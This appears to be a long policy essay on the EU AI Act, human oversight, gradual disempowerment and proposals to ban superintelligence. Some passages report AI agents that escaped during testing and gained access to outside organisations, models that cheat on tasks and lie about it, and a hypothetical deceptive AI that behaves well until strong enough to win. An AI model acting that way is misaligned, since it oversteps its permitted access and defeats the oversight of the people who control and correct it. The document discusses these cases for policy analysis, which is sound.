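Both bans cover a system's effect as well as its objective, so a regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone at the company meant to harm the pensioner. This matters because a model can learn during training to flatter or pressure people without anyone having intended it.

Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Commission, the EU's executive, opened an investigation into X under a law other than the AI Act, after sexual images made with X's chatbot Grok appeared on the platform. Six months later the EU extended Article 5 to ban AI systems that generate child abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The bans took effect on 2 December.

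A woman in a faked image never chose to use the app that made it, so the ban on such images protects the kind of outsider that republicans worry about. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), acknowledges that the new bans limit freedom from interference, calling them "justified interferences" with expression and business. It keeps the bans narrow by allowing developers to build models that could make such images, though they must take reasonable measures to prevent the models from doing so.

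### A person who can overrule the machine

Article 14 requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include those used for hiring, credit, education, public benefits, policing and the courts, and those meant to influence how people vote. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits and resist automation bias, the tendency to trust it too much. The overseer must also be able to disregard or reverse the system's output and stop the system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure," according to the text from the law firm activeMind.legal.

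An official can have that power without being able to use it well. If she reviews 120 benefit claims in an eight-hour day, she has four minutes for each. If the system gets 5% of them wrong, she has to find six mistakes among the 120 recommendations. If she catches half, three people a day still receive a wrong decision.

The Dutch tax authority used a model to select childcare benefit claims for officials to review. In 2021 Amnesty International reported that these officials were not told why the model had given a claim a high risk score. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, in many cases without using the model, and the government resigned over the affair.

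Article 14 would require that overseers get the kind of information those officials lacked. But the overseer works for the bank or agency that made the decision, and the applicant may never learn who the overseer is. Oversight helps people govern their own lives only if they can also require the overseer to review the decision.

None of this applies yet. The amending law postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. According to the law, the delay is due to late technical standards and late preparation by national governments, and the changes do not reduce protection. That is true of the rules as written, but people who apply for jobs or loans in the meantime will have to rely on older law. The amendments also weakened a duty that directly served people's ability to make informed decisions. Companies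 previously had to ensure that staff who use AI understood it, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

### Duties on the most capable models

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Swiss public model Apertus, at about 6 × 10^24, falls just below the Act's threshold. A developer can argue that its model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission can also classify a smaller model as a systemic risk if it considers the model dangerous.

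Developers of models above the threshold must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Most have signed a voluntary code on how to comply, which gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The risks they must consider include biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and "harmful manipulation," according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Developers must therefore assess beforehand whether a model could sway a whole population, whereas Article 5 deals with systems that harm particular people.

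Unlike China, the EU lets developers release models without prior approval, but the Commission's AI Office can demand information, test a model itself, order changes and have the model withdrawn from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). For a company with €40 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €1.2 billion.

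| Rule | Applies from | Maximum fine (whichever is higher) |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on manipulation and exploitation | February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Chatbots must disclose that they are AI | August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Bans on AI for sexual images without consent and child abuse material | December 2026 | €35 million or 7% |
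| High-risk systems, including human oversight | December 2027 or August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reported that Pour Demain, a group that campaigns for strict enforcement, recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

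The AI Office prefers to start with what the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its powers only if those fail. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models.

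The first hard case concerns the AI agents that escaped over the summer. OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three other organisations during testing. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). In early December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By 6 December the Commission had opened no formal proceedings and fined nobody under its new powers.

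The companies may have a defence, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Lawyers told reporters in October that the Act may therefore not cover the incidents. If they are right, the EU has much the same gap as the American bills that apply only from release.

The Commission has a reasonable answer, though. OpenAI said the models involved *included* one it had not released, which suggests that others were already on sale. Developers must assess the risks of the models they have on the European market, and a model's escape during testing is evidence of how well its developer assessed them.

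An open letter to EU leaders, which Pour Demain co-wrote, points to a different weakness. The most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules. The letter calls for the EU to check figures such as computing use and test results independently. The AI Office has the legal power to do this but probably too few staff.

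National regulators, who enforce most of the rules on other companies' AI systems, are further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission whom to contact, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report in the Chinese newspaper Yicai.

### Losing influence step by step

People could also lose autonomy collectively, without anyone manipulating them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that this could happen even if no AI disobeys its users and nobody seizes power. They think institutions have served people fairly well partly because institutions need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Ideas spread only if people find them worth repeating. As AI takes over these roles, institutions can do without people's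 cooperation and have less reason to serve them.

Changes in one area would speed up changes in the others. A company that earns more by replacing its staff can pay for lobbying to remove limits on AI, and AI-written media can make the new arrangement seem normal. Taxes on labour bring in about half of EU tax revenue, which gives governments a financial reason to keep people healthy, educated and employed. That reason would be much weaker if the money came from data centres instead.

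Socialists make a similar argument about workers' bargaining power, but they expect the owners of AI to gain what workers lose. Kulveit and colleagues think the owners could lose control as well. An owner who makes every decision himself will fall behind a competitor who lets AI decide, so competition pushes both to hand more decisions to AI.

People can become dependent on AI through a series of voluntary steps. Suppose a city council asks an AI to draft its budget. The draft is good, so the council keeps using the AI, and after ten years nobody at city hall can write a budget without it. The council is still legally free to reject the draft, and no one has obstructed or deceived its members. There is therefore little ground for complaint if autonomy means freedom from interference or the capacity for choice. Non-domination explains the loss better, since the citizens have less antipower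 than before, but it is still an imperfect fit because there may be no one dominating them.

One objection is that people would still have votes and property, and could use both to take back control. Loyal AI assistants might warn them in time. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that votes and property give people power only while courts, police and officials uphold them, and that each person's assistant would also help that person compete.

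The evidence so far comes mostly from an analogy with oil states. Governments that live on oil money instead of taxes are less democratic on average, though political scientists dispute the cause. Norway was a firm democracy before it found oil and remained one. AI has not yet replaced people in most jobs, let alone in government. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody knows how far it would go before voters stopped it.

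The AI Act hardly touches this problem. Article 14 keeps a person in charge of individual decisions, but a bank that replaced 5,000 loan officers with a model and ten overseers could still comply with it. The rules on courts and voting protect two important institutions, but they also regulate one system at a time. The provision that comes closest to addressing the problem is the Act's definition of systemic risk, which includes harm to "society as a whole." A bold regulator might use it to ask developers to assess their contribution to disempowerment. But the definition covers only risks specific to the most capable models, and each developer could truthfully say that disempowerment would continue without its model.

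The Act has this limit because the EU passed it mainly to regulate products in its internal market, so its rules address whether a product is safe to sell. A country that wanted to keep human influence would also have to decide which public offices only people may hold, how to tax AI and who should own it.

### Does the Act treat adults as children?

Paternalism means restricting people for their own good against their will. Critics say a ban on manipulative AI is paternalistic because it protects adults from products they chose to use.

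The ban restricts the seller, however, and leaves the user free to gamble or to pay for an artificial friend. Its standard is the user's judgement, because it applies only to decisions he would not otherwise have made. Libertarians accept fraud law, which works in a similar way, because a deceived person has not really consented. They could accept the ban on deceptive techniques for the same reason, though perhaps not the ban on exploiting a weakness without deceit.

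Pettit further replies, in a passage Hamilton quotes, that an alcoholic "may thank you for locking up the booze cupboard," so interference that serves a person's own aims need not dominate him. But this works only if the person wants the interference, and nobody asked Europe's chatbot users whether they did. According to *Chapter II*, a guide on the website euaiact.com, a banned practice is unlawful even if the user consents to it. The ban is therefore paternalistic towards someone who knowingly wants a companion that plays on his emotions and empties his bank account. Letting people waive the protection would solve this in theory, but a system good at manipulation would also be good at getting people to waive it.

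The Act's ban on manipulation requires significant harm, so an app that tricks its owner into exercising would normally be legal. Recital 29 also exempts lawful medical treatment and does not treat common and legitimate advertising as harmful manipulation in itself.

### Is manipulation too vague to ban?

Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation, and a vague law with fines of up to 7% of turnover gives officials the discretion that classical liberals fear. But some of the wording already appears in a 2005 EU directive on unfair commercial practices, which covers sellers who "appreciably" impair a consumer's ability to make an informed decision, so courts have two decades of cases to draw on.

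A regulator can also measure distortion. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that popular companion apps answered more than a third of users' goodbyes with guilt or similar pressure. In experiments, people who received such replies stayed and interacted up to 14 times as much as people who received neutral ones. Comparing thousands of users can show that the technique changes behaviour, even though nobody could prove what a particular user would have done without it.

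Those farewells might still be legal, because a few more minutes of chat is not significant harm. If the same technique made a user lose his job, or lose sleep for a year, the harm might be significant. In practice, it is therefore harder to decide whether harm is "significant" than whether a technique is "manipulative." This vagueness probably helps companies more than it hurts them, because a cautious regulator will avoid cases it could lose.

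### Officials in place of companies

Critics also say that the Act replaces domination by companies with domination by officials. In *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, Mei and Broyde (2025) argue that admirers of EU regulation mistake compliance for legitimacy. Companies around the world follow EU rules because breaking them is expensive, which does not show that anyone authorised the EU to govern them. Mei and Broyde want representative communities, including ones as small as tenant councils, to be able to refuse AI systems that exercise public power. A tenant council could sensibly reject a landlord's screening software, but a local body's refusal would not protect anyone from an AI agent that escaped from a laboratory abroad.

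Pettit's test applies to the Commission as well. It can interfere in developers' choices, but not with impunity. Elected legislators set its powers and can change them, as they did in July. The European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote, and the Court of Justice can cancel or reduce a fine. These checks are slow, but an applicant rejected using a rented model has no comparable check on the model's developer.

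The Act has two serious gaps. First, it exempts AI that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes. This is where a state's power over individuals is greatest, and it was the subject of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Second, the people the Act is meant to protect have weaker remedies than the companies it regulates. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, anyone with grounds can file a complaint with the AI Office, but only about systems the office supervises directly. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* notes that complainants must give their names unless they are whistleblowers who work with a provider.

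Authorities must take complaints into account, but Article 85 does not entitle the complainant to a decision. A person harmed by a developer's model may therefore get no response, even though the developer can challenge a fine in court. The EU could narrow this difference by giving complainants a reasoned answer within a fixed time and the right to challenge it in court. The AI Office would need many more staff to answer complaints, and companies could use the procedure to burden their rivals, so the right would have to be limited to people affected by the system.

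## Rules that protect human survival: proposals to prohibit superintelligence

The remedies in the AI Act and in liability law work only if somebody survives to use them. People who want to prohibit superintelligence fear that it might kill everyone or leave people unable ever to regain control. They want governments to stop its development before anyone completes it, instead of judging each model as it appears.

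### The premises and who accepts them

The argument from survival runs as follows.

1. Superintelligence may kill everyone or permanently take away humanity's control over its future.
2. Its developers cannot yet rule this out.
3. The people who would bear the risk have not agreed to it.
4. So the state may forbid anyone to build it.

The best-known defenders of the first premise claim much more than it requires. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. They argue that training shapes how a model behaves but doesn't let anyone choose what it ultimately pursues. A superintelligence with the wrong goals might kill people to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing something else. *A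 Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) also describes disasters that don't require a hostile AI. A state, an institution or one person might use AI to kill everyone, or AI might lead to everyone's death without anyone intending it.

The first premise is only that superintelligence *may* do this, so someone who puts the chance at 5% can accept it. Estimates of that chance vary widely. The three below from 2023 and 2025 appear in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a paper from Soares's institute by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues.

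| Who | Year | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic researcher | 2026 | Above 10% that AI kills everyone within a decade |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | 2025 | 10–25% that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI scientist | 2023 | 20% that AI turns out catastrophic |
| Researchers at leading AI conferences | 2023 | 38% of them gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction |
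| AI experts in a forecasting tournament | 2022 | 3% that AI causes extinction by 2100 (median) |
| Forecasters with strong records, same tournament | 2022 | 0.38% (median) |

These people were not all answering the same question, because a catastrophe would not necessarily cause human extinction. Their answers were also opinions, since no superintelligence has existed to provide data. The lowest figure, 0.38%, dates from before ChatGPT, but even that share of the world's population is about 31 million people.

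Some researchers reject the first premise. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet and object to treating it as a separate species. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, has called the fear of extinction ridiculous. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to giving the danger a fixed probability because it depends on what developers and governments do, and writes that with the right choices they can make the risks "very small."

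That claim is about what developers could achieve, so it is compatible with the second premise. Scher and colleagues point out that developers still cannot reliably stop users from tricking models into giving forbidden answers, or models from cheating on tasks and lying about it. They expect a superintelligence to be much harder to control, and they doubt that anyone could recover from a failure. Anthropic put off training its next model in November because it wanted better security and better alignment (making a model do what its developers intend). It is hard to see how a company in that position could rule out losing control of something far more capable.

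Polling in the United States supports the third premise, though Americans are a small part of humanity. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). About 64% thought nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe, if ever, and 5% supported the status quo, according to *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. No survey has found that most people accept the risk.

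Declining to take a risk for the benefit of a patient whom superintelligence might cure is different from risking everyone else's life, although the patient has not consented to a ban either. Even Nozick let people stop a sufficiently dangerous activity.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that a ban would reduce the danger enough to justify its drawbacks. A ban that merely moved the work to a less careful country would not do this.

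### The right to life as a duty on governments

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction.

Human rights treaties bind states, not companies, so a developer does not break them by taking risks. But a state must also protect people from dangers that others create. The European Court of Human Rights has applied this duty to a waste tip and a reservoir near people's homes. The UN Human Rights Committee says the duty covers "reasonably foreseeable threats," even if nobody dies. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights said in an advisory opinion that states can be responsible for environmental harm abroad that starts on their territory. Druzin and colleagues combine this duty with the precautionary principle and conclude that scientific uncertainty about extinction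 does not justify waiting to act.

Critics such as the law professor John McGinnis answer that the benefits of AI are certain but the existential risk is uncertain. Such critics rely on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's attack on the precautionary principle. Druzin and colleagues reply that Sunstein makes an exception for catastrophes whose probability nobody can calculate. But Sunstein would still have regulators choose the cheapest measure that works, so his exception would support licensing if it made people as safe as a ban.

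The legal argument therefore establishes at most a duty to regulate, and states have wide discretion over how to meet it. A stronger version would make developers prove that a product is safe before they sell it, but in 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to read the precautionary principle that way. Druzin and colleagues also cite a case that Torres Strait islanders brought against Australia over rising seas, in which the Human Rights Committee considered dangers 10 to 15 years away. The Committee found that Australia had violated other rights, but not the right to life.

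Enforcement is a greater problem. China has signed the main treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but never ratified it. The United States ratified it on terms that keep American courts from applying it directly, and does not let individuals complain to the Committee. Campaigners could use the argument in Europe or Latin America, but the treaty would be hard to enforce in the two countries that lead in frontier AI.

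### From a one-sentence statement to a treaty

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, more than 50,000 people soon signed it, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and political figures from the left and the right.

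The first condition, scientific consensus on safety, is about survival. The second, strong public buy-in, is about consent, and it would keep the ban in place until the public wanted superintelligence, even if every scientist thought it safe. The statement does not specify how many scientists make a consensus or which countries' publics count. It is unclear, for example, whether support from 80% of Americans and 30% of Indians would be strong buy-in. This vagueness helped the institute assemble a wide coalition, but a legislature would have to settle these questions.

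Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty to prohibit superintelligence. The United States and China would lead a coalition and hold the first seats on its executive council. The treaty would prohibit training any model with more than 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's frontier AI law. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. Switzerland's public model Apertus was trained with about 6 × 10^24 operations, so the treaty would have prohibited it.

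Inspectors would find existing AI chips with the help of intelligence agencies, supply records and electricity use, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored site. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations.

Limits on chips would not be enough, because better methods reduce the computing needed for a given ability by about two-thirds each year. After five years at that rate, the same result would take about 4 × 10^21 operations, which those 16 chips could perform in a week. The treaty would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but see no other way to keep the limits effective. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills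 for this work, so interviews and whistleblowers could reveal much of it.

A country that broke the rules would first face diplomacy and sanctions. After that, coalition members could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt its work, which could include force. Yudkowsky was more explicit in 2023, when he wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

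| Proposal | What it would restrict | Who would enforce it | When it would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | Not specified | When scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
| Treaty by Scher and colleagues | Training above 10^24 operations, and research towards superintelligence | A coalition led by the United States and China | When alignment research has a record of success and other controls work, possibly after decades |
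| AI Futures Project's plan | The pace of research, so that superintelligence arrives around 2040 | An international agreement | Around 2040 |
| Amodei's proposed law | Using a new frontier model to improve later ones, for its first 60 to 90 days | An American agency, which could lengthen the wait | No fixed date |

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, thinks people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Scher and colleagues don't want a permanent ban, but they want a ban to start early, because once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains models.

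Many developers hope to make superintelligence safe sooner by having AI do the necessary research. Scher and colleagues doubt this will work, because the first models able to help might not be trustworthy, and people would have to rely on their research before knowing whether they could trust the models.

### Could accidents or unemployment bring about a ban?

Scher and colleagues admit that no government is ready to sign such a treaty. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne argue that preventing small AI accidents may make extinction more likely, because people who never see the danger will not demand a ban. They suggest letting such accidents happen and using them to win support for a ban.

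Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, think this would be hard to justify because it accepts harm to real victims for the sake of a ban that may never come and may prove unnecessary. It could also fail in practice. Companies can describe a small accident as a bug they have fixed, a very large one may come too late, and a deceptive AI might behave well until it was strong enough to win.

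The breach at Hugging Face in July 2026 partly tested whether an accident would lead to a ban. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said the breach made OpenAI pause its own training, and later said that developers might have to slow down. Harm to a company's computers was enough to worry the industry, but no government banned anything, and perhaps only an accident that killed people would lead one to do so.

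Sterri and Skjelbred would instead rely on unemployment to build support for a ban. If AI replaced workers quickly, unions in many countries could demand a freeze on frontier research, and employers threatened by AI might join them. Slow replacement would not have this effect, because workers would lose their jobs one by one and blame themselves. People who want a ban might therefore have to support faster automation for now and oppose policies that soften its effects.

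This is less cruel than allowing fatal accidents, since societies generally let firms replace workers with machines. But the two philosophers concede that mass unemployment could bring authoritarians to power, raise tension between countries and leave more skilled people willing to misuse AI. They also accept that the strategy might backfire if people found out about it. It conflicts with the case for a ban as well, because campaigners who object that developers risk people's lives without consent cannot easily justify a strategy that imposes job losses on the same people without asking them.

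### Why each developer keeps racing

Even a developer who fears superintelligence has a reason to keep working on it. In the table below, two rivals each choose to restrain their work or race. The first number is the row player's payoff and the second is the rival's. Higher numbers are better.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Race | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Racing gives each side 4 instead of 3 if its rival shows restraint, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival races. Racing is better in both cases, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both showed restraint. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise of restraint does not solve it, because each side gains by breaking its word.

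An enforced penalty of more than 1 for racing makes restraint the better choice for a developer, whatever its rival does. The penalty must be larger if inspectors miss some violations. If they catch half of them, it must exceed 2.

Suppose instead that a developer racing alone is likely to lose control of what it builds, so it gets 2 rather than 4. If its rival holds back, a developer now gets 3 by holding back and 2 by racing, so neither has a reason to break an agreement that both are keeping. But if its rival races, a developer still does better by racing. Holding back is therefore worthwhile only if a developer thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. Verification can then be enough without a penalty, because it gives each developer grounds for that confidence.

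The kind of game that AI developers face therefore depends partly on how dangerous they believe superintelligence is. Yudkowsky would put the lone racer's payoff far below 2, while someone who expects a careful winner to be safe would keep it near 4. Governments cannot be sure which belief a rival holds, so a treaty would be safer with both inspections and penalties.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that competition keeps any company or country from slowing AI development alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic had also raised the idea of a joint pause that developers could verify, but a critic quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* said it was not "a genuine call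 to slow down."

Amodei thinks the race can also improve safety. If good researchers choose the most careful employer, rivals copy its practices, and he says Anthropic has often seen this happen. The effect is plausible for measures that place little burden on a company, such as publishing a safety report or admitting outside evaluators. But a company that delayed for a long time could lose its lead, and a rival that copied the delay would give up its chance to overtake.

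### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, its CEO, Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and said no incident had prompted the decision. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

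*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that Anthropic's delay of one training run will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic continued its research, so the run can start with better methods in January.

The company also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. According to Lifland, if developers kept this up while AI automated its own research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same forecasting model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

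| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before each new model does AI research | 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence |
| 15% cap on computing used to improve capabilities | About a year to the point where AI progress accelerates sharply |

The last estimate comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), which proposes that independent auditors check how companies use their chips. Larsen and Dean expect even a year to be too little unless governments use it to agree on something more durable. All four figures depend on one group's model, and that group wants a much longer slowdown. But the figures are small because a company that delays one step can use the time to prepare the next, and this is true whatever the exact forecast.

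Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and none of Anthropic's voluntary steps comes close to providing that much time. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow down a little when he needs to stop. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a milder complaint about earlier changes of pace. He told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

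Amodei agrees that voluntary steps are insufficient and wants a law that could block dangerous training as well as releases. He still opposes a full pause because he believes that developers can build AI safely and that authoritarian states would otherwise build it first. Lifland would pause as soon as possible to show China that America is serious, then negotiate, and resume only if China were determined to race. The two disagree mainly about how long it will take to make AI safe. If it takes a year or two, America might slow down enough on its own, but if it takes ten years, no American lead is long enough and an agreement with China is essential.

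### Surveillance and world government

A worldwide ban might require a world government. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explored this in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far nobody has drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear weapons might have been one if anybody could have made them from glass, metal and a battery. Bostrom argues that if the urn contains a black ball, civilisation can survive only with very effective policing, strong global governance or both. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" that records video and sound all day, and acknowledges that such a system could make a tyranny permanent.

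That danger may be as serious as extinction. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential, and a world tyranny with no foreign rival might last as long as people did. Anyone who wants a ban because extinction is irreversible therefore has to take irreversible tyranny seriously too.

Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more likely than the treaty to end in tyranny. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. The treaty would also involve more monitoring of chips than of people. A frontier model needs thousands of specialised chips, which are much easier to find than a laptop. Nuclear inspectors have worked in most countries for decades without anyone creating a world government.

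The risks of extinction and tyranny can be weighed together. Suppose racing to build superintelligence carries a 10% chance of extinction and a 5% chance of permanent tyranny, and a ban would lower the chance of extinction to 3%. If both outcomes are equally bad, the ban is worthwhile if its chance of ending in tyranny is below 12%. Someone who thinks racing carries only a 1% chance of each outcome would be right to reject the ban.

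The treaty's surveillance would probably grow. If secret research continued, the computing power needed to build a dangerous system would fall until household computers could supply it. Scher and colleagues say it would be wrong to monitor those computers, so they would restrict research instead. That means tracking scientists and stopping some of them from publishing, and an American court might well treat a ban on publishing as a prior restraint. China and the United States would also decide when the ban on superintelligence ended, and people in other countries would have no vote. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries, but a council that began with two members would provide little international control.

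### The benefits a ban would postpone

A long ban would also delay any benefits superintelligence could bring. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect that once AI can replace human researchers, it will produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. The possible benefits they mention include much longer healthy lives and enough wealth to give everyone what billionaires have today.

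About 62 million people die each year, so delaying superintelligence by a year would lead to at most that many preventable deaths, even if superintelligence would end all death on the day it arrived. Under that assumption, a one-year delay would save more lives than it lost only if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. A 20-year delay would have to lower the risk by about 15 points. By this calculation, someone who puts the risk at 5% should accept a delay of a few years at most, while someone who puts it at 25% could accept two decades.

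The real loss from a delay is almost certainly smaller, because no technology would end all death at once and new medicines take years to test. Scher and colleagues would also let people keep using current models and building specialised ones, such as those for self-driving cars. The calculation leaves out future generations, who would lose everything in an extinction but relatively little from a delay. Including them makes a long ban much easier to justify, but people disagree about how much weight to give those who do not yet exist.

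Rapid technological progress is a risk in itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century's inventions arriving ten times as fast, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. At that pace, governments would have to make similarly serious decisions about new weapons and new forms of AI, with little time to correct mistakes. This is a reason for slower progress even if superintelligence would never attack humans.

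### Resilience in place of restriction

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) write that both AI executives and many of their harshest critics overrate what the technology can do by itself. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that organisations, professions and regulators will change much more slowly and so limit its effects. Because they also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they want society to become better at withstanding harm, which they consider the most neglected defence. This could mean repairing software faster, checking orders for synthetic DNA or stockpiling vaccines.

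A country can build resilience without China's agreement, which is an advantage over any ban. Resilience also works against criminals, hostile states and careless companies, and it needs no inspectors in laboratories.

Scher and colleagues answer that some attacks are much cheaper than the defence against them, with biological weapons as a likely example. Even where defenders eventually win, as they might in cybersecurity, attackers could for a time use AI to find vulnerabilities faster than people fix them. A superintelligence might also invent weapons that nobody had prepared for. Resilience could therefore be enough against the misuse of models like today's but fail against an AI that planned around every defence.

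Whether such an AI is close depends partly on whether models can do AI research without people. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks whose results a computer can check and open-ended work. In their tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. But industry employees wrote in July that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. Governments have time to strengthen their defences and can still restrict training later if Kapoor and colleagues are right, but that time may be short if the companies are right, and a treaty would take years to negotiate. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time. The bottlenecks they describe would also slow governments, which would need years to prepare hospitals, power grids and courts.
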